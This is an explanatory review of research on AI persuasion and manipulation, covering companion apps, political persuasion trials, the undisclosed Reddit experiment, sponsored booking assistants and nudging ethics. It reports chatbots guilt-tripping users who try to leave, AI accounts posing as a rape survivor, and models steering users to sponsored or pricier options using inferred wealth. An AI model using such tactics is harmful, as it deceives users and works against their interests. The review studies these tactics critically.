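The team then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user talking.

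| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's figure for companion apps, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31.2%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt ("I exist solely for you") and fear of missing out, in which the chatbot hinted that it had more to tell. Some chatbots described physically holding the user back.

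These rates come from conversations with a simulated user, and the apps might respond differently to someone who has used them for months. The audit also doesn't show whether the companies intended the replies. A model could learn to write such replies from stories and role play, or from training that rewards long conversations.

To measure the effect on people, the team built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a goodbye, got one of six replies chosen at random, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

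| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The increase in engagement of up to 14 times reported in the paper's summary refers to the number of messages. People who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again, so even three or four messages is a large multiple. The most effective reply kept people in the chat about 82 seconds longer.

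The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious. Several of the other replies made people angry, which led them to write back but not to stay much longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person offered to come back after eight that evening.

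The chatbot did not need any information about the person, since everyone in a group got the same sentence. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Appeals to guilt might still work better after a long relationship, which these short sessions could not test. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the results may not hold for someone who has to be somewhere. The experiments ended with the session and did not measure whether people used the app more the next day.

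The hint was the most effective reply and also among the least resented. People who read it rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more likely to say they would leave the app or warn others about it. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes such subtle tactics tempting for companies. An app whose chatbot begged or grabbed users would probably lose some of them, but a company that tracked only cancellations and complaints might never notice a problem with the hint.

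## Whether knowing the person makes AI arguments more persuasive

The experiments with charity appeals and advertisements left the value of personal data unclear. Trials on political opinions test it on a much larger scale. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, give an AI facts about some of them but not others, and compare how much their answers change. If a richer user model makes the AI more persuasive, answers should change more among the people it has facts about.

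### Tailored and generic messages

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an early large trial in which GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues for 8,587 people. Some read a message tailored to the demographic and political details they had just given, and others an untailored one. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20. If tailoring made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 23% of the time, so the trial doesn't show that tailoring backfired. There was also no sign that tailoring helped, regardless of which details GPT-4 used or how many it had.

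Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected tailored messages to persuade more than generic ones, and conversations to persuade more than either. In May 2024 they ran two US studies, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's position using a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change.

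All four shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and none was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The studies could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

### What an 81% increase in the odds means

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI arguments more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). People debated either GPT-4 or another person, and in some debates the opponent had demographic information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of increasing people's agreement with its side were about 81% higher than a human opponent's.

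A 50% chance means odds of 0.5/0.5, or 1. Raising those odds by 81% gives odds of 1.81, which is a chance of 1.81/2.81, or 64%. The increase in percentage points depends on the starting chance.

| Chance with a human opponent | Chance after an 81% increase in the odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| 20% | 31% | 11 points |
| 50% | 64% | 14 points |

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the result from Salvi's team as an 81.7% higher chance. That would raise a 50% chance to 91%, a much larger effect than the team found.

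The 81% increase compares GPT-4 that had personal data with human debaters, so it combines the benefit of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had over people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) incorrectly cites it as the advantage of a personalised persuader over one without personal data. The debates are evidence that a personalised chatbot can out-argue ordinary people, but isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it.

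### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest trial tested personal data alongside other possible causes of persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model. The model argued for an assigned position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving facts. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

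The preprint's figure of 76,977 "participants" counts responses, and people could take part in more than one conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of people at more than 42,000. The difference affects precision because researchers learn less from two answers by one person than from answers by two people.

The team supplied personal data in three ways. Some models received the person's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others were trained on earlier conversations labelled with people's views and nine demographic and political details. In the third approach, a separate reward model used all this information to choose the reply most likely to change the person's mind. The table compares the average benefit of personal data with that of other changes, in points on the 100-point scale.

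| Change | Additional persuasion |
|---|---|
| Reward model, used with open Llama models | 2.32 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 points |
| Personal data | 0.43 points |

A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and personal data made it about 5% more persuasive. This benefit was probably real, with an estimated range of 0.22 to 0.64 points, but it never exceeded one point for any method in any study. Argyle and colleagues' null result is consistent with a benefit this small, which their study would have been far too imprecise to detect.

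Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. One method used a reward model trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to recognise replies that change people's minds. The reward model scored at least 12 possible replies at every turn. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Changing the prompt raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, from 8.34 points with the basic instruction to 10.60 with the instruction to use facts.

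These percentages are the largest gains, whereas the 0.43-point gain from personal data is an average, so comparing them exaggerates the difference. When the team added the reward model to commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points, not much more than the gain from personal data.

### More claims, less accuracy

Instructing models to use facts worked better than having them appeal to people's moral values, and the models that made the most checkable claims tended to be the most persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that measure, using personal data added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

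*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that quantity matters. In 18,978 conversations, AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length.

The extra claims were often less reliable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

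The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. When the team told a Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. But some positions may be hard to defend without false claims. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 people in the US. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories.

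Giving facts doesn't always make a model more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same instruction with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but made GPT models considerably less persuasive.

### Compared with campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to compare AI with ordinary political advertising. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but only the first experiment, in August 2025, included an advertisement.

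One of its questions was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The researchers also planned to show an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the page blank, so they used the result of an earlier study instead, which weakens that comparison. Chatbots moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement.

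The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so they got more of people's attention than a short video did. The comparison shows the advantage of a whole conversation over a typical advertisement, but it doesn't separate the effect of the arguments' quality from that of their quantity. The chatbots achieved this result without the experiment giving them a profile of the voter, so a campaign wouldn't need a detailed user model to benefit from a chatbot.

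### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Participants in these trials knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, to test persuasion where people argue by choice. Members post an opinion for others to challenge, and can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind.

The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes AI-run accounts that commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the language models saw only the post. For a personalised reply, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that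 it would write like a member of the community.

The software drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful or unethical content. The accounts usually waited at least ten minutes before posting, to look natural.

The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The table shows how often comments earned a delta.

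| Kind of comment | Earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI reply | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI reply | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI reply in the community's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Reading a person's history raised the success rate by 1.2 points, which is well within the margin of error, so the true benefit could be several points or none. The abstract doesn't report how often the guesses about people were right, and a wrong guess could make a reply worse.

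The large gap between AI and human comments is harder to explain by chance, but the comparison was uneven. The AI chose the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes anyone who wrote a quick objection. More than half of the original posts also dropped out, and those that remained may have come from people more willing to reconsider. Even so, the personalised replies did better on average than 98% of the community's experienced debaters.

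None of the people the team tried to persuade had agreed to take part. The researchers told the community only after the experiment, and its moderators objected publicly in April 2025. The community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and some of the accounts had claimed invented identities, including that of a rape survivor. Such a claim deceives the reader even if the rest of the argument is sound, because an argument from experience depends on the experience being real. A further objection to the personalised replies is that people had posted their comments publicly but had not agreed to let software infer their ethnicity and politics from them in order to change their minds.

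In the researchers' defence, the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them. The risk of changed behaviour is a reason to hide which comments came from AI, but a weaker reason not to ask the community beforehand whether it would accept such an experiment. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish a full paper.

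### Why personal data added so little

Most of these trials gave the AI little information about each person. An AI that knows only that a woman is 45, lives in Leeds and votes Labour can infer little about why she opposes a new bypass. She might worry about noise, the cost or losing a wood she walks in, and each worry needs a different argument.

A chatbot without a profile of the user can still tailor its replies to what she tells it during the conversation, so a trial that compares it with one that has a profile measures only what the profile adds. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two kinds of conversation with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. In both, the AI responded to the particular claim the person had described, but it tailored its arguments to their values in one and to information in the other. Both reduced people's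 confidence in the claim, with no significant difference between them.

Personalisation also has less room to improve an argument that is already strong. If the best evidence about the bypass would persuade most people in Leeds, an AI gains little by adapting it to each person, and may be less persuasive if it replaces a good fact with a remark about the person being a parent.

Matching the AI's manner to the user's personality seems to help even less. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5 that was either extroverted or introverted. People rated it as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but matching their personality had little or no effect on these ratings. This preference for agreement is of limited use for changing someone's mind, though it could help reinforce a view they already have.

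Finally, most of the trials measured the effect of one message or conversation. A user model might become useful only after weeks, once the system has learned which arguments a person ignores. But people may dislike a system that seems to know them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information.

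After the first day, people in both personalised groups said they were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than those without personalisation. The group whose chatbot used the questionnaire then largely caught up. The chatbot with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so its instructions to personalise, rather than the data, may have put people off. Relationship advice differs from political argument, but the result gives reason to doubt that a chatbot becomes more influential as soon as it knows more about a user.

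### What voice and long records might add

The main opinion trials didn't give the AI people's tone of voice, or months of their emails, clicks and screen activity. The longest record was the 100 Reddit comments, which the software reduced to five traits. The trials are good evidence that demographic data makes arguments little more persuasive, but they don't test a model as detailed as the one Shaikh and colleagues built from screenshots. Such a model might reveal that someone is about to lose their job or has just quarrelled with a friend, which could matter more than their age.

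A small experiment suggests that giving a chatbot signals from a person's body could make it more persuasive. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets hold spoken debates with GPT-4 Turbo. In half of the debates, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size. People's views moved towards the chatbot's in 53% of the debates with sensing and 26% of those without. However, in the debates with sensing, but not in the others, the researchers also told the chatbot to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. That instruction alone might have produced some of the difference, and 24 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

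A better test would give every chatbot the same instructions and, with people's consent, vary the record it could use. One group would get a chatbot with their own long record, another a chatbot with a stranger's, and a third a chatbot with none. If the stranger's record worked as well as the person's own, any gain in persuasiveness would come from the chatbot's manner rather than from information about the person. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a related audit, in which 160 people asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts with its memory on and off. This is a practical way to test whether stored information changes the answers, though it doesn't measure whether the answers change anyone's vote.

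A user model could also help a persuader choose whom to approach and when. Most of the opinion trials couldn't measure this because the researchers decided who would have a conversation and when. A model that adds half a point to an argument's effect could still be valuable if it identifies the few people who are undecided, or detects when someone starts to have doubts.

### From trials to ordinary life

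Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will make as much difference as some fear. Researchers pay people to discuss a subject. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, which Simon thinks is harder than making a persuasive argument. Changing a view that someone already holds is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for a traditional one. The saving is modest because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

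Two months later, a field experiment strongly supported this argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for their own purposes. Those who already used AI could bring a summary of what their old assistant had stored about them. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants kept the ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

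Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the question, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

In the hidden campaign, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. The subject never came up for 40% of the people in that group, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The mentions were short, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open campaign, and people who saw more of them were no more persuaded. Users also rated this assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that campaigned harder might lose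 customers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws a similar conclusion from the lack of visible real-world effects, despite the laboratory results. This is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because a successful hidden campaign might leave few traces and there would be no comparison group. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory, but stresses that this is hard to measure.

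The reply to Simon is that small effects and rare opportunities to persuade can still matter when an assistant has a very large number of users. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a week would have 510,000 about elections or voting, and users would have raised the subject themselves. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues deliberately made their assistant restrained, and changed only its instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did, although users and auditors would notice the result more easily.

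Simon's point about attention also applies less to shopping than to politics. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but someone who asks which fence panels to buy has already chosen the subject and wants a recommendation. People in the sponsored-book experiment had also come to choose a book, and the persuasive chatbot had a large effect on them.

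## The difference between assisting a user and steering one

Someone who asks a chatbot which fence panels to buy wants the answer to affect what they choose, so a changed choice doesn't by itself show that the chatbot worked against them. A task assistant and a decision-shaping system can send the same message. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tells a person to stand up. If the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the agent may be supporting their interests. If the agent's main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rule about customers' behaviour, the same message may be exploitative manipulation. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the system works and whom it serves, not just the text of the message.

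### Questions to ask of any product

The difference between assisting a user and steering one depends on who set the goal. A user who asks for a quiet hotel under $200 has set one. But *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that many important decisions come up before a person has settled on a goal. Someone who wonders whether to leave their job may not know yet if they want more money or more rest, and an assistant that immediately compares salaries partly makes that choice for them.

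*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) separates three kinds of measure that an operator might reward. Signals that track users' benefit create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if a developer knows the ratings are misleading but does not fix the error because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict, because the developer then gains from its own decisions about how the system treats users.

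Whether an AI system assists its user or steers them can depend on who pays for it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent whose platform has secretly instructed it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Charging users a subscription removes that conflict but can create another, because the company gains when users find it hard to leave.

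One difference between assisting and steering is whether the user can see the influence. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an agent that argues for a particular outcome can use personalisation to change people's decisions without changing how they rate the agent. Asking users whether they trust an assistant is therefore a poor way to find out if it has steered them. The paper recommends that such agents show users what outcome they are advocating, whose objective it serves and how personal information changed their argument.

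One test of whether a system assists or steers is whether the user can correct it and refuse what it offers. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that deciding whether to use something an AI made doesn't necessarily give a person control over what the AI does. For example, a traveller who can only accept or reject three suggested hotels can't tell the assistant that it is wrong about their budget. To have real control, they would need to be able to change an earlier instruction, delete a false inference and turn down an offer permanently.

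A product can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A labelled advertisement serves the seller, but users can see that it does. A free wellness app might serve its users well while hiding how it influences them.

### One travel assistant with two rewards

In an invented example, Omar has a meeting in Boston and asks a travel assistant for a hotel. He mentions that he slept badly on his last trip. He reads several reviews about noise and closes a page that shows a $300 room. The assistant also has his earlier bookings, in which he usually took the first hotel on the list. It infers that he cares about sleep, has a limited budget and decides quickly. It finds two suitable hotels.

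| Hotel | Price per night | Predicted satisfaction after the stay (out of 10) | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, on a side street | $150 | 9 | $15 |
| Plaza, on a main road | $220 | 6 | $44 |

The assistant predicts that Omar will book one of them, with a 70% chance that he takes whichever comes first. If it lists the Garden first:

expected satisfaction = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1

expected commission = 0.7 × $15 + 0.3 × $44 = $23.70

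If the assistant lists the Plaza first, expected satisfaction falls to 6.9 and expected commission rises to $35.30. An assistant that the company rewards for Omar's later satisfaction will therefore list the Garden first, while one rewarded for commission will list the Plaza first, even though both have the same observations, user model and predictions.

The loyal version influences Omar as strongly as the other one, because moving any hotel from second place to first raises its chance of a booking from 30% to 70%.

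The two versions differ more as they learn. After the trip, the first receives Omar's rating and may learn that he values a quiet street more than a short walk to his meeting. The second receives only the booking and the commission. It may learn that he is less careful late at night, or that the words "a good night's sleep before your meeting" help sell a room on a noisy road. Both get better at predicting what Omar will do, but the second's better predictions make it more likely to sell him a room that doesn't suit him.

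Most companies have reasons to want both outcomes. A travel site that disappoints its customers will lose them, and one that earns nothing will close. It might therefore combine the two rewards:

reward = satisfaction + *w* × commission

Here *w* is the number of satisfaction points the company would give up for an extra dollar. Suppose it is 0.05. The extra $11.60 from listing the Plaza first then counts as 0.58 points, which is too little to outweigh the Garden's lead of 1.2 points, so Omar sees the better hotel first. But if the Plaza's predicted rating were 8, the Garden's lead would be 0.4 points and the Plaza would come first. A hybrid like this recommends the better option when the options differ a lot, but favours the more profitable one when they are close. Users will rarely notice a bad recommendation, though the small losses add up over millions of bookings.

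### What language models do when the interests conflict

A company that builds its assistant on a language model may steer users just by adding a sentence about its partners to the instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much, and 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Under the same instructions, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

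Users can defend themselves against sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. When the user asked for the table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. The table works when seeing both options makes the better one obvious, but the user has to think of asking for it. It is less help when the assistant recommends a harmful kind of product. In a separate test without the table, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

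Companies would also find it hard to detect steering with their usual sales tests, because bookings can rise whether an assistant finds better matches or oversells worse ones (Liu, 2026). In *TourMart*, Liu instead keeps the traveller and the trip the same and changes only the message. With one language model playing the traveller, a message written with commission in mind raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points compared with a plain list of facts. With another model, the increase was 3.5 points, which was not significant in the main test. Liu chose trips that the simulated travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, so the figures can't be applied to real customers, but a travel company could use the method to test its own assistant.

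Liu also suggests why "Sponsored" labels may work poorly in chatbots. On a results page, the label sits beside one of ten hotels, so the reader can give that hotel less weight. If an assistant condenses the page into one sentence of advice, there is no obvious place to put the label.

### Nudges and the lack of a neutral order

Omar's assistant has to list one of the hotels first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein based their defence of nudges on this kind of fact. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) summarises their argument that because people respond to even subtle features of the setting in which they choose, anyone who designs a menu or an app will influence them and might as well do so for good. Nudges can have large effects. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites research in which automatic enrolment raised the share of new employees in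 US retirement plans from 49% to 86%, although they could still opt out.

The argument shows that it is unreasonable to demand that an assistant have no influence at all. Listing the hotels in random order would still favour one of them, and alphabetical order would favour the Garden on every search. Handing the choice to an AI agent doesn't avoid the problem either. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also cites evidence that such agents are more susceptible than people to designs meant to influence people, so a booking site could nudge Omar's assistant before he sees any options.

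But the argument doesn't justify every way of choosing the order. The assistant must put some hotel first, but the company doesn't have to pick the one with the highest commission or find out when Omar is too tired to compare hotels. Automatic enrolment also treats all employees alike and needs no information about their weaknesses.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes assistants that ask questions and help people reach their own judgements. Omar's assistant could ask whether he cares more about quiet or a short walk, then rank the hotels by his answer. The question would still influence him by directing his attention to noise and distance and away from price, but he would know why the Garden came first and could change his answer. Many people would rather skip such questions when choosing a hotel, but they are worth the time in a decision about a job or a mortgage.

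### Nudges that adapt to each person

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that data-driven systems make nudging much more powerful. A speed hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, calculates another from the car's new position and current traffic. Yeung calls such continuously updated, personalised nudges "hypernudges". They adjust to what the person does, to changes around them and to patterns across the population, and one company can apply them to millions of people at once.

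Constantly adjusting guidance isn't wrong in itself. People like Google Maps because they chose the destination and want the route to adapt, and a fixed map would serve them worse. But drivers who welcome a detour around a traffic jam have not agreed to one that takes them past a sponsor's restaurant.

Yeung's main objection is to influence that people don't understand, particularly if it exploits weaknesses in their reasoning. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that it displays healthier food more prominently so that customers are more likely to choose it. Customers who read the sign and stay have arguably accepted the nudge. The sign might also make the nudge less effective. Yeung quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who says such techniques "work best in the dark". A designer could test a prompt by telling users what it is for. If it then stops working, their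 earlier approval of it was probably not informed.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues treat secrecy as central to manipulation, which they define as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a psychiatrist's advertisement. Showing the psychiatrist's contact details to visitors to a health website is unlikely to be manipulative, but showing the advertisement only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst, would be. The second campaign might bring more people into treatment, but Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation does harm even when it leads people towards their own goals, because it leaves them unable to understand why they acted as they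 did. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh that harm.

Someone who starts exercising because of hidden prompts may be grateful and see no harm in them. Susser and colleagues would reply that people want their lives to reflect their own judgement, even if an expert could choose better. That argument is convincing for choosing a career or a spouse, but much less so for choosing a hotel. It is also weaker if the person asked for the hidden prompts, because they chose to use them.

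*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a different problem with the definition, which covers both too much and too little. If an influence counts as hidden whenever a chatbot fails to announce it, ordinary conversation is full of manipulation. Yet some manipulation is open. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are mostly failed attempts at hidden ones. This is hard to square with the companion chatbots that begged users not to leave, because their pleas were obvious and disliked but still kept people in the chat a little longer. Secrecy is therefore a useful warning sign, but pressure that a person can see may also be manipulative.

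### What people want to want

Chaudhary and Penn borrowed James Williams's phrase about technology that affects what people "want to want" when they warned of an intention economy. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving. The second want is a desire about a desire, and it helps determine what kind of person the smoker is trying to become. An assistant that sells Omar one expensive room costs him $70, but one that praises expensive hotels for two years might lead him to think cheap ones are beneath him and be glad to think so.

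*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a process in which a system's own objectives become part of a user's preferences through long interaction. If this happened to Omar, even rewarding the system for his satisfaction would no longer protect him, because he would sincerely rate the Plaza a 9.

The strongest reply is that all preferences have outside causes. Omar's taste in music came from his father and his taste in food from the city where he grew up. If an outside cause made a preference inauthentic, nobody would have preferences of their own. Susser and colleagues accept that culture and other people shape everyone. For them, a person is autonomous if they could reflect on their motives and endorse them, even if they never do. Omar would probably keep his taste in music after remembering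 where it came from, but he might not keep his taste for expensive hotels after learning that an assistant had cultivated it to earn commission.

This test is reasonable for most cases, but it could fail in the one that worries Williams. If the assistant has also changed the standards by which Omar judges his own tastes, he may endorse them whatever he learns about their origin. Detecting that would require comparing him with similar travellers who used a different assistant for the same two years, so the danger is hard to confirm or rule out. People's views hardly changed in the eight-week experiment on hidden political persuasion. That is some reason to doubt that assistants can easily reshape deeper values, although the assistant in that experiment rarely raised the subject it was meant to influence.

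### Facts that people never disclosed

An assistant can steer people by using facts they never told it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or emails of invented users and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from fixed lists. The requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", did not mention money. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthier users cost $198 more on average.

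The models could do this from emails alone. When they saw only subject lines, wealth made no significant difference to their recommendations, but they adjusted them after opening messages about investments or debts. Hiding one kind of sensitive information often failed to help, although blocking financial information removed most of the gap. When employment information was blocked instead, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew by 40%, apparently because it relied more heavily on the remaining financial clues.

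A pension company sends a customer a statement so that the customer can plan for retirement. If the customer lets an assistant sort their inbox, the assistant has to read the statement. If it then uses the statement to pick a more expensive flight, that purpose is unrelated to why the company sent the statement or why the customer gave the assistant access. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which underlies the General User Model's Audit step, explains what is wrong with this better than the idea that some facts are secret. Under the theory, the norms of a setting cover who sends information, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what terms it is shared. Priyanshu and colleagues count the assistant's use of the statement as a breach even if the user ends up better off.

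A strict reading of the theory would rule out some of the most useful things an assistant can do. Gumbo's moving plan, for example, depended on combining information from different settings. That case is different in that the user presumably expected the budget to affect the plan. But expectations about AI assistants are still forming, and companies help to form them. If enough assistants read pension statements before choosing flights, people may come to expect it, and the theory would then give less reason to object.

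### Bystanders and the limits of consent

Much of what an assistant reads was written by someone other than its user. Suppose a colleague emails Omar that she missed a deadline because of her divorce. She has told Omar, and perhaps expects him to be discreet, but she hasn't agreed to let his assistant store the fact or draw conclusions about her. Omar can't consent for her. She can't correct the assistant's mistakes about her, and she may never find out that it inferred anything. A considerate designer would have the assistant keep facts about other people only if a task needed them, such as a guest's allergy when the user is booking a dinner.

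Consent also works badly for the users themselves. Yeung cites a 2008 estimate that reading every online privacy policy they accepted would take a person 244 hours a year. Nissenbaum describes a transparency paradox, in which a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter. People also have to agree before anyone knows how a company will later use their data. Each disclosure may seem harmless even when combining hundreds of them causes harm.

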